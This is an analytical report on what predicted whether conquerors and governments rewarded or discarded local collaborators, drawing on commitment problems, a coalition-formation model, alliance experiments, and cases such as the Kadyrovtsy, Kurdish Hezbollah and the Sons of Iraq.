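# What predicted whether collaborators with a conqueror were rewarded or discarded

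## Who counts as a collaborator, and what counts as a reward

Conquerors, empires and governments fighting rebels have rarely won control on their own. They relied on local people for soldiers, guides, information and officials, usually promising land, office, pay or protection in return. Some victors kept their promises for generations, while others cheated, disarmed or killed their helpers, sometimes within a few years of winning. Scholars have proposed several explanations for the difference, and the question is which of them, if any, an ally could have used to predict how it would be treated.

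Two militias from the early 2000s were treated very differently. In Chechnya, a group of former rebels called the Kadyrovtsy changed sides and fought for the Russian state, which took them into its security forces once the insurgency had receded. In Iraq, from 2006 on, Sunni insurgents who became known as the Sons of Iraq changed sides and fought Al Qaeda in Iraq alongside the government and the American-led coalition. The bargain included places in the state security forces, but after Al Qaeda's defeat the government of Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki persecuted many of them instead. *Loyal allies or threats to the polity?* (Papadimitriou, 2022) compares the two cases. Both groups had fought members of their own community on behalf of a state that their community did not control.

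A collaborator, or ally, is a local person, faction or people that knowingly helps an outside power win or hold control. The victor is the power that gains control with that help, whether a conqueror, an empire or a government. "Collaborator" implies no moral judgement here, although it often does in ordinary use. For German and French readers the word recalls the Nazi occupation, and nationalist histories in former colonies have applied it to traitors. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, therefore uses "cooperation" for most dealings between colonisers and colonised, and keeps "collaboration" for people who volunteered knowing that the newcomers would profoundly change or destroy the local order. The neutral sense suits this report better, because whether a victor rewarded an ally does not depend on whether the ally was right to help.

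"Knowingly" excludes some people whom the documents present as willing. European agents wanted proof of consent to show rival powers and their own governments, and Bührer and colleagues warn that the agents often got it by coercion. A chief's mark on a treaty is therefore weak evidence of an alliance. "Outside" includes a national government that fights rebels for control of their own region or people, as Moscow did in Chechnya.

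### Three settings

Some conquerors stay and need local help long after the fighting stops. Colonial empires, for example, could never send enough governors and tax collectors to run the territory they had taken. They commonly used indirect rule, governing a conquered people through its existing rulers rather than their own officials. Xypolia, in *Divide et Impera*, argues that Britain adopted indirect rule out of necessity rather than liberal intention, because it cost less and provoked less opposition. When the conqueror stays, an ally can remain useful for decades, and the conqueror's successors eventually inherit the promise made to that ally.

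A government that uses local militias against a rebellion is in a different position. *Militias in Civil Wars* (Jentzsch, Kalyvas and Schubiger 2015) defines militias as armed groups that work alongside regular forces or independently of the state to protect the local population from insurgents. When the insurgents lose, much of that job disappears. The government remains, has its own army, and must decide what to do with armed men it no longer needs.

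An outside power may also win for a time and then leave. The harkis were Algerian Muslims who served as auxiliaries in the French army from 1954 to 1962, and independent Algeria regarded them as traitors. This is the successor problem in its most severe form, because the government left to keep the promise never made it and may be the enemy the ally fought. Iraq partly belongs in this group. After American troops left in 2011, the fate of the Sons of Iraq depended on al-Maliki's government.

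### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson gave the best-known account of why victors bargain with local people. In a 1972 essay, which he called a sketch for a theory of collaboration, he asked how a handful of European officials had controlled the varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how comparatively small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave. Earlier theories explained empire by Europe's finance or strategic rivalries, but Robinson argued that local collaboration and resistance shaped when empires arose, what form they took and when they fell.

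As Xypolia summarises the mechanism, the outsiders come to an arrangement with a local elite, which then has to make it work within its own society, with its fixed interests and institutions. A collaborating chief therefore has to keep bargains with both the outsiders and his own people. If he hands over too much tax or labour, he may lose his hold on his people, and with it his value to the outsiders. Robinson also paired the ruling elite with a counter-elite, so that when one changes its stance towards the outsiders, the position of the other changes too.

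The terms of collaboration therefore change as either side's need for the other changes. The first British representatives in the south Indian state of Hyderabad, in the late eighteenth century, arrived as potential clients of its ruler, the Nizam. They had to follow Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy, and the Nizam would cooperate only if they supplied troops to use against his Indian adversaries. By the late nineteenth century, the balance had shifted toward colonial states, which were replacing chiefs with their own bureaucracies. Bührer and colleagues count this among the main causes of decolonisation, because it left the colonial state out of touch with its subjects. If they are right, colonial states misjudged how much they still needed the chiefs.

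Later work has kept the core of Robinson's idea about collaborators. MacDonald, in *Networks of Domination*, argues that European conquest succeeded most where the invaders could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among elites. Nexon and Wright define empires by rule through intermediaries and by the distinctive contract the centre has with each periphery, which suggests that one ally's terms are a poor guide to another's. Bührer and colleagues are more critical. They think the thesis may have been something of a truism, and they object that it reduces many different groups to colonisers and colonised and attends mainly to elites. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces a dispute over whether British influence outside the colonies should be called an empire. That dispute concerns a larger theory that Robinson built with John Gallagher, and the point about collaborators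 can hold without that theory.

Robinson mainly wanted to explain empires, but his theory also predicts that an ally's reward should rise and fall with the victor's need for that ally. Testing this requires evidence of need other than how well the victor treated the ally, because otherwise the theory cannot fail. Such evidence could include how few soldiers and officials the victor had on the spot, or whether another local faction could do the same job.

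### Three yardsticks for a reward

An ally counts as rewarded when it receives most of what the victor promised, or ends up clearly better off than comparable people who did not help. It counts as discarded when the victor or a successor withholds or takes back the promised reward, or punishes or abandons the ally. Applying these definitions requires knowing what the victor promised, where the ally stood before, and what became of neighbours who stayed neutral or resisted.

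Different measures of reward can give different results, as an invented case shows. The town of Maren pays its king a tenth of its harvest. An invader promises to exempt the town permanently from all tax if it sends him three hundred archers. Maren sends them, the invader wins, and he then takes a fifth of the harvest every year. A nearby town that resisted him now pays a third and has lost its best fields. Another town that sent nobody and shut its gates to both armies pays a fifth.

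Maren did not get what it was promised, and it is worse off than under the old king. It has done well compared with the town that resisted, but compared with the neutral town it lost its archers and gained nothing. Which neighbour is the right comparison depends on what Maren would otherwise have done, and that is seldom on record. If the old king had taken half the harvest, Maren would have gained a great deal from the invasion, even though the invader broke his word. Such a town could be called both rewarded and discarded, so it is best recorded as "mixed", with each result stated separately.

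Real cases are harder to score, partly because the promise can be difficult to find. Bolte, Joo and Mukherjee (2021), in *Security Consolidation in the Aftermath of Civil War*, note that peace agreements often leave out the militias that fought for one side or the other, and that those groups are rarely at the negotiations. A commander may have made them a promise that was never written down.

It can also be hard to tell whether an outcome was a reward. Bolte and colleagues followed 132 militias that had fought on the winning side of civil conflicts ending between 1989 and 2014. Governments took 24 of them into the army or other security forces. Another 55 "disintegrated", mostly without being betrayed. In most of these cases the government ran a formal demobilisation, and some militias that had backed victorious rebels preferred to go home. The remaining 53 were neither integrated nor disbanded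 during the period studied. A fighter who wanted a pension and a discharge may have done well when his militia disbanded, while a place in the army can be worth little. Koren and Mukherjee (2022), in *Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal*, describe how senior officers fill the top posts with their own people and keep former militia commanders out of important operations.

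### Whose reward, and when

The answer also depends on whether the unit is a leader, an organisation or a whole people. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose forefathers had served the Mughal empire and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He also described how the East India Company's misgovernment was draining Bengal's wealth at the expense of the local nobility, the gentry and ordinary people. An official in his position could prosper while his province grew poorer. Counting organisations hides a similar split, because Bolte and colleagues date a militia's entry into the army to the year most of its members joined, and the rest may have received nothing. A claim that a victor rewarded "the Chechens" or "the Sunnis" therefore needs to be checked against who got the posts.

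Whether a collaborator counts as rewarded depends as much on the horizon, the number of years after victory at which the outcome is scored. A five-year horizon mostly tests whether the victor that made the promise kept it, while a fifty-year horizon tests whether the victor's heirs did. A horizon shorter than five years would miss a good deal. Among the militias that were absorbed or dissolved, the change came on average about four years after the war, and a Guatemalan paramilitary force, the Policía Militar Ambulante, waited two years for its real entry into the military.

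No militia in Bolte and colleagues' data can be followed for fifty years, because the earliest of their wars ended in 1989 and their observations stop in 2014. Chechnya will not reach the fifty-year mark before the middle of this century. Evidence over that span has to come from older conquests, where the allies who lasted are also more likely to have left records.

### Comparing cases in pairs

Five explanations are worth testing, and each names something that may have kept a victor to its word or tempted it to break it:

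- the ally's own armed strength, which makes a broken promise costly;
- the ally's continuing usefulness after the victory;
- rivals, either competitors of the victor who might take the ally up, or competitors of the ally who might replace it;
- the victor's reputation among people whose help it will want later;
- what the victor wanted in the first place, above all whether it wanted the ally's land.

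All five relate to the commitment problem, in which people have little reason to believe a promise if the promiser will later be strong enough to break it and will benefit from doing so.

A paired comparison takes two allies who gave similar help in similar circumstances, ideally to the same victor, but differed in one of these factors. If the explanation is right, their outcomes should differ in the expected direction. If they fared alike, either the factor made no difference in that case or something else cancelled its effect. A single ally can also be compared before and after a factor changed. Turkey cooperated with the Kurdish Hezbollah, an Islamist group unrelated to the Lebanese one, against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), but persecuted Hezbollah's members en masse immediately after the PKK's unilateral ceasefire in 1999.

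Few pairs of collaborators differ in only one respect. Bolte and colleagues found that governments were about three times as likely to dissolve a militia whose ethnicity or religion differed from that of the ruling elite, and that medium-sized armies were the most likely to absorb their militias. Comparing an ethnic insider with an outsider could therefore easily lead a researcher to credit the wrong cause. Papadimitriou's cases in Chechnya, Turkey and Iraq avoid this problem because they all involve people who fought their own community for someone else's state, and that shared trait cannot explain their different fates. But Papadimitriou chose the cases because their outcomes differed, and some explanation will nearly always fit a handful of cases chosen that way. It is safer to choose pairs that differ in the factor being tested and then look at their outcomes.

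Large samples would help, but there were none until recently. Jentzsch and colleagues observed in 2015 that most studies treated a civil war as a contest between the state and the rebels, and tended to disregard the armed groups that fought for the state. In 2017 Sabine Carey and Neil Mitchell called the "afterlife" of militias "unexplored territory", a remark that Bolte and colleagues took as their starting point. Papadimitriou still wrote in 2022 that very little was known about what happens to pro-government militias once the rebels lose.

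Later counts cover related questions. Koren and Mukherjee studied 160 pro-government organisations in 144 post-war settings to see how absorbing such groups affects the peace. Their model predicts renewed fighting by the twelfth year in 94% of settings where the government took them into the security forces, against 45% where it did not. A victor therefore has reason to be wary of giving its armed allies places in the security forces, which may be the reward they most want. Both teams recorded what became of the militias but did not measure what governments had promised them, so any test of broken promises still has to rely on individual histories.

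## Why a victor's promise does not enforce itself

The invented town of Maren sent an invader three hundred archers in return for a permanent tax exemption, and he taxed it anyway. Some invented numbers show why he might break his promise and how he can lose by doing so. The kingdom is worth 100 to him, and his chance of taking it is 40% alone and 60% with the archers. The exemption would cost him 10 and be worth 10 to Maren, and sending the archers costs the town 3. If both sides keep their word, the invader's expected winnings rise from 40 to 54 (60% of 90), and Maren's expected gain is 3 (60% of 10, less 3).

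Once he has won, though, he has already had the archers' help and cannot lose it by breaking his promise. He now weighs 10 of tax against the harm Maren could do to him. If a revolt would cost him 4, he collects the tax. Anyone in Maren who foresees this before the war will value his promise at no more than 4, the most he would give up to avoid a revolt. Sixty per cent of 4 is 2.4, which does not cover the cost of the archers. So the town keeps them at home, and the invader misses a bargain that would have been worth 14 to him.

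The commitment problem can arise even when a conqueror sincerely makes his promise. By the time he has to keep it, he has what he wanted and the collaborator has nothing left to withhold.

If the victor grants the reward in advance, the ally can break the bargain instead, as the town could by taking its exemption and keeping its archers. Monthly payment works better, but it suits wages more than the land and offices that collaborators usually hoped for, because a victor cannot hand those over until he holds them. An ally promised land or office has to rely on something that will still give the victor a reason to keep his word after he wins, such as the ally's own weapons or the victor's need for future helpers.

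A leader has the same difficulty with his own followers. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. In his model of leaders competing for power, a leader who answers to no third party can credibly recruit only limited support. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because supporters who can punish him have reason to trust his promises. The invader's captains may well belong to such a court, but Maren probably does not. A captain who would protest if the invader cheated another captain may not care what happens to a town of foreigners.

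Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), reviewing work on power sharing in authoritarian regimes, distinguish sharing power from sharing only the spoils, which the ruler can take back. To share power, the deal must also move some power to the other side, so that the ruler loses something by reneging. By this test, command of a fortress protects a collaborator better than a pension does, even if the pension is worth more money. They add that institutions could bind the ruler, but where institutions are weak, a promise to set up new ones is as hard to believe as any other promise.

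### When somebody else inherits the promise

Suppose the invader keeps his promise and leaves Maren untaxed until he dies. His daughter inherits the kingdom. She never needed the archers or promised anything, and most people who remember the bargain are old. She may keep the exemption out of respect for her father, but she may equally decide to tax a rich town that pays nothing. This is the successor problem. The father's honesty solved the commitment problem in his lifetime, but it does little to solve this one.

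A long-term promise has to survive each change of ruler. If each new ruler had an 80% chance of honouring the exemption, it would have about a 33% chance of surviving five successions. The real chances are unknown and surely differ from one ruler to the next, but the arithmetic shows how an ally could deal only with fairly trustworthy rulers and still lose the exemption within a century or two.

The successor problem also makes permanent privileges cheap to offer. A sixty-year-old king who permanently exempts a town from tax may be sincere, but he gives up perhaps ten or fifteen years of his own revenue, and his heirs lose the rest. An ally might reasonably prefer a smaller reward that it can collect immediately over a large permanent privilege.

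Power can pass to a successor suddenly and by means other than inheritance. The harkis, France's Algerian auxiliaries, faced a new government as soon as Algeria became independent, and the Sons of Iraq were left to al-Maliki's government once the Americans had gone. A more honest patron would not have been enough to protect either group.

A promise can outlast the person who made it if the successor would lose by breaking it. The ally may still be useful or dangerous to the new ruler. Breaking the promise may also weaken the new ruler's own claim to power, since a king whose title rests on his father's charters takes some risk in declaring one of them void. A successor who overthrew the old government doesn't have this reason to keep its promises.

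### A model in which nobody can be trusted

So far this section has considered one victor and one ally. Most victors had several allies, and allies can protect or endanger one another. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) presents a simple model of this situation. The final version was published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

In the model, each player has a certain amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everybody else and take the whole prize. A subgroup with more than half of that group's power can then expel the rest, and this continues until nobody wants to go further. The survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power, so each player wants to be among them and wants their combined power to be as small as possible. A player who joins a group today cannot credibly promise not to turn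 on its other members tomorrow.

A group is self-enforcing in this model if every smaller group that could take it over would itself fall apart. A single player is self-enforcing by definition, since there is nobody left to expel. Larger groups can then be worked out from smaller ones.

If two players have powers of 6 and 5, the stronger has more than half of the total and expels the weaker, even though the weaker contributed nearly half of the strength that won the prize. A pair survives only if its members are exactly matched, because then neither has more than half. The model therefore predicts that an ally left alone with even a slightly stronger victor will be expelled.

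Now take three players, with powers 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so a group needs more than 6 to expel anyone. No player has that much alone, but any two do together. Every pair is unequal, though, so once two players had expelled the third, the stronger would expel the weaker. The weaker player in any pair can foresee this and will refuse to join, so all three stay.

Adding a player with power 10 to a stable trio with powers 3, 4 and 5 brings the total to 22, so a group needs more than 11 to expel the others. The new player falls just short alone, but the trio has 12. The new player cannot break up the trio by offering one or two members a better deal, because it would have more than half the power in any such smaller group and could then expel its partners. With the players of power 4 and 5, for example, it would have 10 out of 19. The three weaker players therefore expel the strongest.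 If the new player's power were 13, it would have more than half of the total of 25 and would expel all three.

Something similar happened in an experiment with real people. In *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), players formed a coalition first and settled the split of the prize afterwards. A strong player could then ask to renegotiate. Under those conditions, strength could become a disadvantage.

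The strongest player does not always lose, however. Suppose four players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, which total 23, so a group needs more than 11.5 to expel the rest. If the 2, 4 and 7 expelled the 10, as in the previous example, the 7 would hold more than half of their combined 13, so the 2 and the 4 will not agree to it. The 4, 7 and 10 do form a stable trio, because the 10 holds just under half of their combined 21 and the stronger member of any pair could expel the weaker. They expel the 2 and divide its share among themselves, which raises the 4's share from about 17% to 19%.

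The actors with strengths 4 and 2 are both weak compared with the actor with strength 10, but only the 4 is safe. Without the 4, the 10 would be stronger than the 7 and the 2 combined, so the 7 has a reason to defend the 4. The 2 has no such protection, because the 4 and the 7 can hold the 10 in check without it. In this model, third parties protect an ally because they would be next if it fell. Their gratitude and the ally's past service make no difference.

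A newcomer, even a weak one, can also make an ally unsafe. If a player with power 2 joins a stable trio with powers 3, 4 and 5, then the 2, 3 and 4 can form a new stable trio that holds 9 of the 14 units of power. Each of them gets a larger share in that trio than in any other, so they expel the 5, even though it has lost no strength and done nothing wrong.

When players have roughly equal power, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each double the previous size plus one. A group of two is unstable because one member is always slightly stronger and can expel the other. A group of three is stable because any two who expelled the third would be left as an unstable pair. Groups of four, five and six are unstable because three members can hold a majority of the power, expel the rest and stay together. In a group of six, the slightly stronger half has just over half the power. A group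 of seven is stable because a majority needs at least four members, and groups of four, five and six are all unstable.

These sizes assume that the players are nearly, but not exactly, equal. If they are exactly equal, a pair is also stable, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8. There is no reason to expect a real alliance to follow either series. The more robust result is that purges can stop before only one person is left. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote in a later paper, thought that a junta would tend to shrink to one man over time. In their model, it may stop at three or seven because each survivor can see that the next expulsion would put him in danger.

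*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) cites the two Roman triumvirates, which give the argument a rough test. Each was an alliance of three leaders who took power together and soon turned on one another. In the first, Crassus died in 53 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war within four years, as one would expect of an unequal pair. The second fits less well. Octavian pushed out Lepidus in 36 BC, and Antony did not stop him, though he should have seen that he would be next. Octavian defeated Antony five years later. One could argue that the model still fits because Lepidus's soldiers had gone over to Octavian, leaving Lepidus with almost no power. But this shows how much the model's predictions depend on the leaders' relative strength, which nobody can measure beforehand.

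### Where the model departs from conquest

In this model, a conqueror with more than half of all the power would expel every ally at once, but many conquerors did not. Some governments took allied militias into their security forces after recent civil wars, though presumably most of those governments had the stronger army by then. The model must therefore leave out some of what kept these allies in place.

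The model assumes a prize of fixed size. An ally who speaks the language and knows who owes what tax makes a conquered province worth more, but in the model he brings only his power, and losing him leaves the others no worse off. Robinson's collaborating chiefs mattered mainly because they raised the value of what was conquered, which the model leaves out. If a player of power 2 doubled the prize, the others would have good reason to keep him.

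The model also assumes that players lose nothing by expelling another. The expelled player cannot burn the harvest, join an enemy abroad or fight a guerrilla war for ten years. This matters because even a weak ally may be able to do more damage when expelled than its share is worth. The assumption is easy to miss because the word "power" suggests an ability to do damage, while in the model it only determines who wins a vote that the stronger side can never lose.

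The model also does not settle whose power to count. The first British representatives had to approach the Nizam of Hyderabad as clients. He was in the position of the 5 facing a 6, or much worse, if we count the whole British state, but the two might have been nearly equal if we count only the troops that Britain could spare for Hyderabad. The right way to count probably changed as troops became cheaper to move.

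An ally able enough to run a province may also be able to seize it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, explain that dictators often hire political loyalists for jobs that require competence as one way to survive. If victors reason similarly, an ally's ability can count against it even while the victor still has plenty of work for it.

### Allies in the laboratory

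The conflict that brings two groups into an alliance also affects how they part, so it is hard to tell from history what caused a break. An experimenter can instead make allies out of strangers and then change one condition at a time.

Ke, Konrad and Morath used the same basic game in two studies. Players A and B are allies against player C, and the prize is 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each player chooses how many tokens to spend and loses those tokens, win or lose. The allies' chance of winning equals their combined share of all tokens spent. If they win, they either split the prize or compete for all of it under the same rules, without C.

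A player who cared only about money would never want the second contest, because each former ally would spend 112.5 tokens in it and could expect to end up with 112.5 instead of the 225 from an equal split. The prospect of a fight should also weaken the alliance beforehand, which is why Maren's archers stayed at home. If A and B are certain to split, in theory they spend 50 tokens between them against C's 100 and have a one-in-three chance of winning. If they are certain to fight each other afterwards, they spend 18 against 72, and their chance falls to one in five.

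In the experiment reported in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), the rules required some winning alliances to split the prize equally and others to fight over it. Pairs of strangers played the same contest. Former allies fought each other "even more vigorously" than the strangers did, and allies who expected a fight put less into beating their shared opponent.

An earlier version of the paper makes it less certain that former allies fight harder than strangers, as the published result suggests. It used sessions run in 2010 with 240 students, only 24 of whom were in the group of strangers. Ke and colleagues found no significant difference between former allies and strangers, and the prospect of a fight did not reduce the allies' effort either. More of the former allies said afterwards that they had tried to keep their spending low for the other's sake (37.5%, against 16.7% of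 the strangers), but on average they had spent about as much as the strangers. Having fought side by side did not make people gentler when dividing the prize in either version.

The Max Planck Society's summary, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), advises allies to agree before the conflict how they will divide the spoils. This worked in the experiment because the software enforced the division. A conqueror and his allies have no such mechanism, so either side can ignore the agreement, which is the original commitment problem.

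The later study, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, comes closer to the real difficulty because the winners could choose whether to split the prize or fight over it. It had 282 student subjects at the University of Munich, each playing 24 rounds. After a victory, A and B chose separately, and one vote to fight was nearly always enough to start a contest. In one version, a peaceful split gave 70% to one ally, chosen at random after the victory, and 30% to the other. In two others, the allies had to declare before facing C whether they meant to split or fight, either privately to the experimenters or publicly to the other players. They could change their minds later without penalty.

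| Version of the game | Players who chose to fight | Winning alliances that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no declaration | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Split of 70% and 30% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, private declaration | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public declaration | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Those who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, more than the predicted 112.5, so a former ally with an even chance of winning could expect about 60 tokens from the fight. The player offered 30% of the prize would have had 135 tokens for certain, but Ke and colleagues found that this player was 31 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than the one offered 70%. Many people were willing to lose money rather than accept the smaller share.

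Players were also more likely to start a fight when they had spent more than their partner on beating C. The danger came mostly from the side that felt it had received too little, whereas in the commitment problem it comes from the stronger side, which no longer needs to reward its partner. Some collaborators who ended badly may have rebelled because the victor gave them less than they thought they had earned, and the record then shows a victor putting down a revolt. Scoring such a case as a discarded ally, or as treachery by the ally, requires knowing who moved first and what the ally had received by then.

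Public declarations of peaceful intent did not reduce fighting. Nearly nine in ten players publicly declared that they would split, and fights broke out about as often as when nobody declared anything. Most players did what they had declared. But when declarations were public, about 10% of the choices after a victory were fights by players who had declared they would split, compared with under 6% when declarations were private, so some players probably promised peace to influence others.

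Players planning to fight had a reason to lie about it. When a player publicly announced a fight, the partner spent about 31 fewer tokens against C, while a player who lied lost nothing. A conqueror looking for allies is in much the same position. Honest and dishonest conquerors both have reason to declare friendship, so an ally can learn little from such a declaration.

Because the experimenters assigned the conditions, we can reasonably attribute the jump from 24.0% to 54.5% to the unequal split. Historical cases rarely allow such a clean comparison. The percentages do not transfer to conquests, though, because the two allies were equals, and the same spending bought each of them the same chance of winning. A conqueror deciding whether to cheat a town is usually much stronger than the town and may lose little by fighting. Breaking the agreement may therefore tempt him more than it tempted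 the students, who each stood to spend a third of the prize on the fight.

Other features of the game push the opposite way. Players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so nobody could build a reputation for keeping promises, and a former ally was no use after the victory. The stakes were a few euros, and a player who lost a fight returned in the next round with a new partner. A town deciding whether to resist a king would think much harder before voting to fight. The game also had no third player, like the 7 in the coalition model, with a reason to step in before one former ally ruined the other.

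## Allies who kept their own armed forces

An ally with its own soldiers can go to war over a broken promise, which is the simplest reason to expect armed allies to do well. If Maren had kept enough archers to make a revolt cost the invader 12 instead of 4, the invader would have lost 2 overall by collecting 10 in tax and provoking a revolt.

The same archers also give the conqueror something to fear. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the town will someday open its gates to his enemy, which would cost him 20. Leaving Maren armed costs him 5 on average, plus the 10 in tax that he gives up, for a total of 15. Crushing the town costs 12, so he crushes it. Without the archers, Maren would only have paid the tax.

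Arms therefore protect an ally only if they make it hard enough to fight but not too frightening to leave alone. Both conditions can change without any action by the ally. A victor in the middle of one war can't easily start a second, but doing so becomes easier once the first war ends. The victor's fear depends on what it believes about the ally. Bolte and colleagues argue that an ethnic difference between the rulers and a militia leaves each side unsure of the other's intentions after a war, and that governments break up such militias for this reason. Koren and Mukherjee linked giving militias places in the security forces to renewed war, but found a lower risk where militias got a share in the government instead. A cautious victor might therefore prefer to reward armed allies with political office.

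### Two sets of armed allies in Chechnya

Akhmat Kadyrov, Chechnya's chief mufti, was a leading figure in the first war against Moscow (1994–1996) and changed sides at the start of the second, in 1999. *The Kadyrov Question* (Iliyasov, 2026) describes how Kadyrov built a force from relatives, friends and neighbours, then enlarged it by negotiating the surrender of rebel fighters. The Kremlin backed and paid him, and he kept order and stayed loyal. A bomb killed him in 2004, and his son Ramzan took over the force. By 2005, according to Papadimitriou, the Kadyrovtsy had replaced federal troops as the main force fighting the rebels, and from 2007 they gradually joined the state's security services.

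Ramzan Kadyrov's Chechen forces have kept most of their independence within the Russian state, although militias usually lose theirs when a state absorbs them. Analysts at OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, estimate in *More than life at stake* (2026) that Kadyrov had fewer than 10,000 armed men before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and has had more than 20,000 since. They officially belong to federal ministries but are largely autonomous. Moscow also sent Chechnya about 121 billion roubles ($1.3 billion) in 2024, which was 82% of the republic's budget revenue. In September 2026 Kadyrov won another term with an official 99.85% of the vote (Meduza, *Putin-backed Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov wins reelection with a record 99.85%*, 2026).

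About 26 years after the father's bargain, the family has been richly rewarded. Ordinary Chechens have benefited much less. They live with abductions and arbitrary arrests, and public employees must give part of their wages to a foundation the family controls.

Kadyrov's armed men would make him hard to remove, and Russia had already fought two wars over Chechnya. That fits the claim that arms protect an ally. But Iliyasov gives other reasons for Moscow's patience. Putin values Kadyrov's constant displays of personal loyalty, and replacing him would mean admitting that the Kremlin's Chechen policy had failed.

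Moscow's other armed Chechen allies offer a closer test. Several commanders independent of the Kadyrovs had also brought their men over to the Russian side. The best known were the Yamadayev brothers, who had their own connections in Moscow. Papadimitriou writes that the federal government valued these groups as a check on the Kadyrovs. By his account, Ramzan Kadyrov eliminated the rival commanders in a series of assassinations between 2006 and 2009, and the federal government did not intervene. Most of their fighters joined his forces.

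The Yamadayevs had soldiers, a record of service and a patron, but like the weakest player in the coalition model, they were discarded once a stronger ally no longer needed them. Their men fared much better, since the winner could use trained fighters but not rival commanders.

Kadyrov's military strength is easy to overstate. One estimate puts 14,000 Chechen personnel at the Ukrainian front at the end of 2025, but OSW thinks the true figure is probably several times lower because the units rotate. His men mostly do police work, and his best-known regiment took in about 3,000 former Wagner Group mercenaries from outside Chechnya. The FSB, Russia's security service, keeps its largest regional directorate in Chechnya, and Kadyrov does not control it. He could make his removal bloody, but he lacks the forces to march on Moscow.

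Kadyrov's position may not outlast him or Putin. Reports since 2019 have described Kadyrov as seriously ill, which he denies. OSW expects that after his death the Kremlin would have more reasons to dismantle the arrangement than to keep it, and that it would have to begin by taking control of his security forces, above all the republic's interior ministry. Iliyasov thinks that any successor to Putin would at least consider replacing Kadyrov. The fifty-year outcome is therefore still open, and the analysts expect it to depend on who controls those forces.

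### Two Kurdish militias in Turkey

Kurdish Hezbollah, founded in the early 1980s, wanted an Islamic state, which Turkey's secular army would never have accepted. But in the early 1990s both were fighting the PKK. Papadimitriou, whose master's thesis relies on published scholarship, describes a covert arrangement between them that the Turkish state has never officially admitted. Hezbollah's gunmen allegedly killed or abducted hundreds of suspected PKK members and sympathisers, mostly in the cities of the south-east. The police arrested many Hezbollah members but quietly released many of them.

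At first glance, Turkey seems to have discarded Hezbollah once it no longer needed the group as an ally. Turkey captured the PKK leader Abdullah Öcalan in February 1999, and the PKK declared its ceasefire in August. Police killed Hezbollah's leader in a raid in January 2000, and by 2002 the state had arrested about 6,000 of the group's members.

But the cooperation had ended several years earlier. In the mid-1990s Hezbollah reportedly made its own truce with the PKK, and arrests of its members then rose. Late in 1997 the Turkish authorities declared Islamism a greater internal threat than Kurdish separatism. In March 1999, five months before the ceasefire, a raid on a safe house uncovered thousands of documents showing how far Hezbollah had spread beyond the Kurdish south-east. So the state feared Hezbollah before the PKK stopped fighting. The ceasefire probably mattered because it freed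 soldiers and police for a campaign that would previously have tied up too many of them.

Hezbollah's place among the discarded allies is doubtful, because nobody has found a promise that Turkey broke. The group had also apparently stopped helping years before the worst of the crackdown, which a before-and-after comparison starting in 1999 would miss.

Turkey's treatment of the Village Guards makes a better comparison. They were also Kurds, whom the state had armed and paid to keep the PKK out of their villages. They kept their weapons after the ceasefire and remained allies of the state, partly because the PKK might return. That reason concerns their usefulness more than their strength. But the Village Guards also depended on the government for their pay, and each man was tied to a known village. Hezbollah ran its own affairs in secret and had followed Kurdish migrants into other parts of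 the country. Its greater independence seems to have done it more harm than good.

### The Sons of Iraq

The Sons of Iraq were by far the largest of these forces. From June 2007, American commanders hired former insurgents and their sympathisers to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods. Most of the reliable numbers come from *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction. Almost 100,000 men in nine provinces had enrolled by the summer of 2008, and the Americans spent about $370 million on the programme. In the spring of 2008, attacks were killing about 75 guards a month.

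The Americans had told the men that these posts were temporary and would lead either to the security forces or to training and a civilian job. They could not deliver this themselves, because the jobs were in the Iraqi state. Nouri al-Maliki's government promised to employ all 95,120 men whom the two sides had verified, with 20% going to the security forces and 80% to other ministries. It planned to finish hiring them by the end of 2009. The Americans began handing over control of the men in October 2008, starting with 51,135 in Baghdad, and finished in April 2009. The government made no new job offers after November 2009.

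| Province | Registered men | Civilian ministries | Security forces | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | 50,425 | 30,476 | 6,804 | 74% |
| Salah al-Din | 10,051 | 0 | 1,481 | 15% |
| Diyala | 8,688 | 0 | 463 | 5% |
| Anbar | 4,044 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Five other provinces | 20,195 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All nine | 93,403 | 30,476 | 8,748 | 42% |

The totals run to December 2010 and leave out 1,717 men who had quit the programme. The security forces took 8,748 men, while the plan implied roughly 19,000. These figures may overstate how many men were hired, because the auditors describe the 39,224 placements as job offers in one passage and as men employed in another. Some men turned down work as janitors or drivers, which they thought beneath them. The zero for Anbar, however, makes the province look worse than it was, because many of its tribesmen had already joined the local police.

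Some of the government's excuses were reasonable. It said it needed the men at their checkpoints during the March 2010 elections, and forming a new cabinet then took most of the year. Iraq would have struggled to find jobs for nearly 100,000 men, many with little schooling, even if its leaders had wanted to. But Papadimitriou reports that al-Maliki and his Shia allies saw the Sunni militias as a potential threat from early on.

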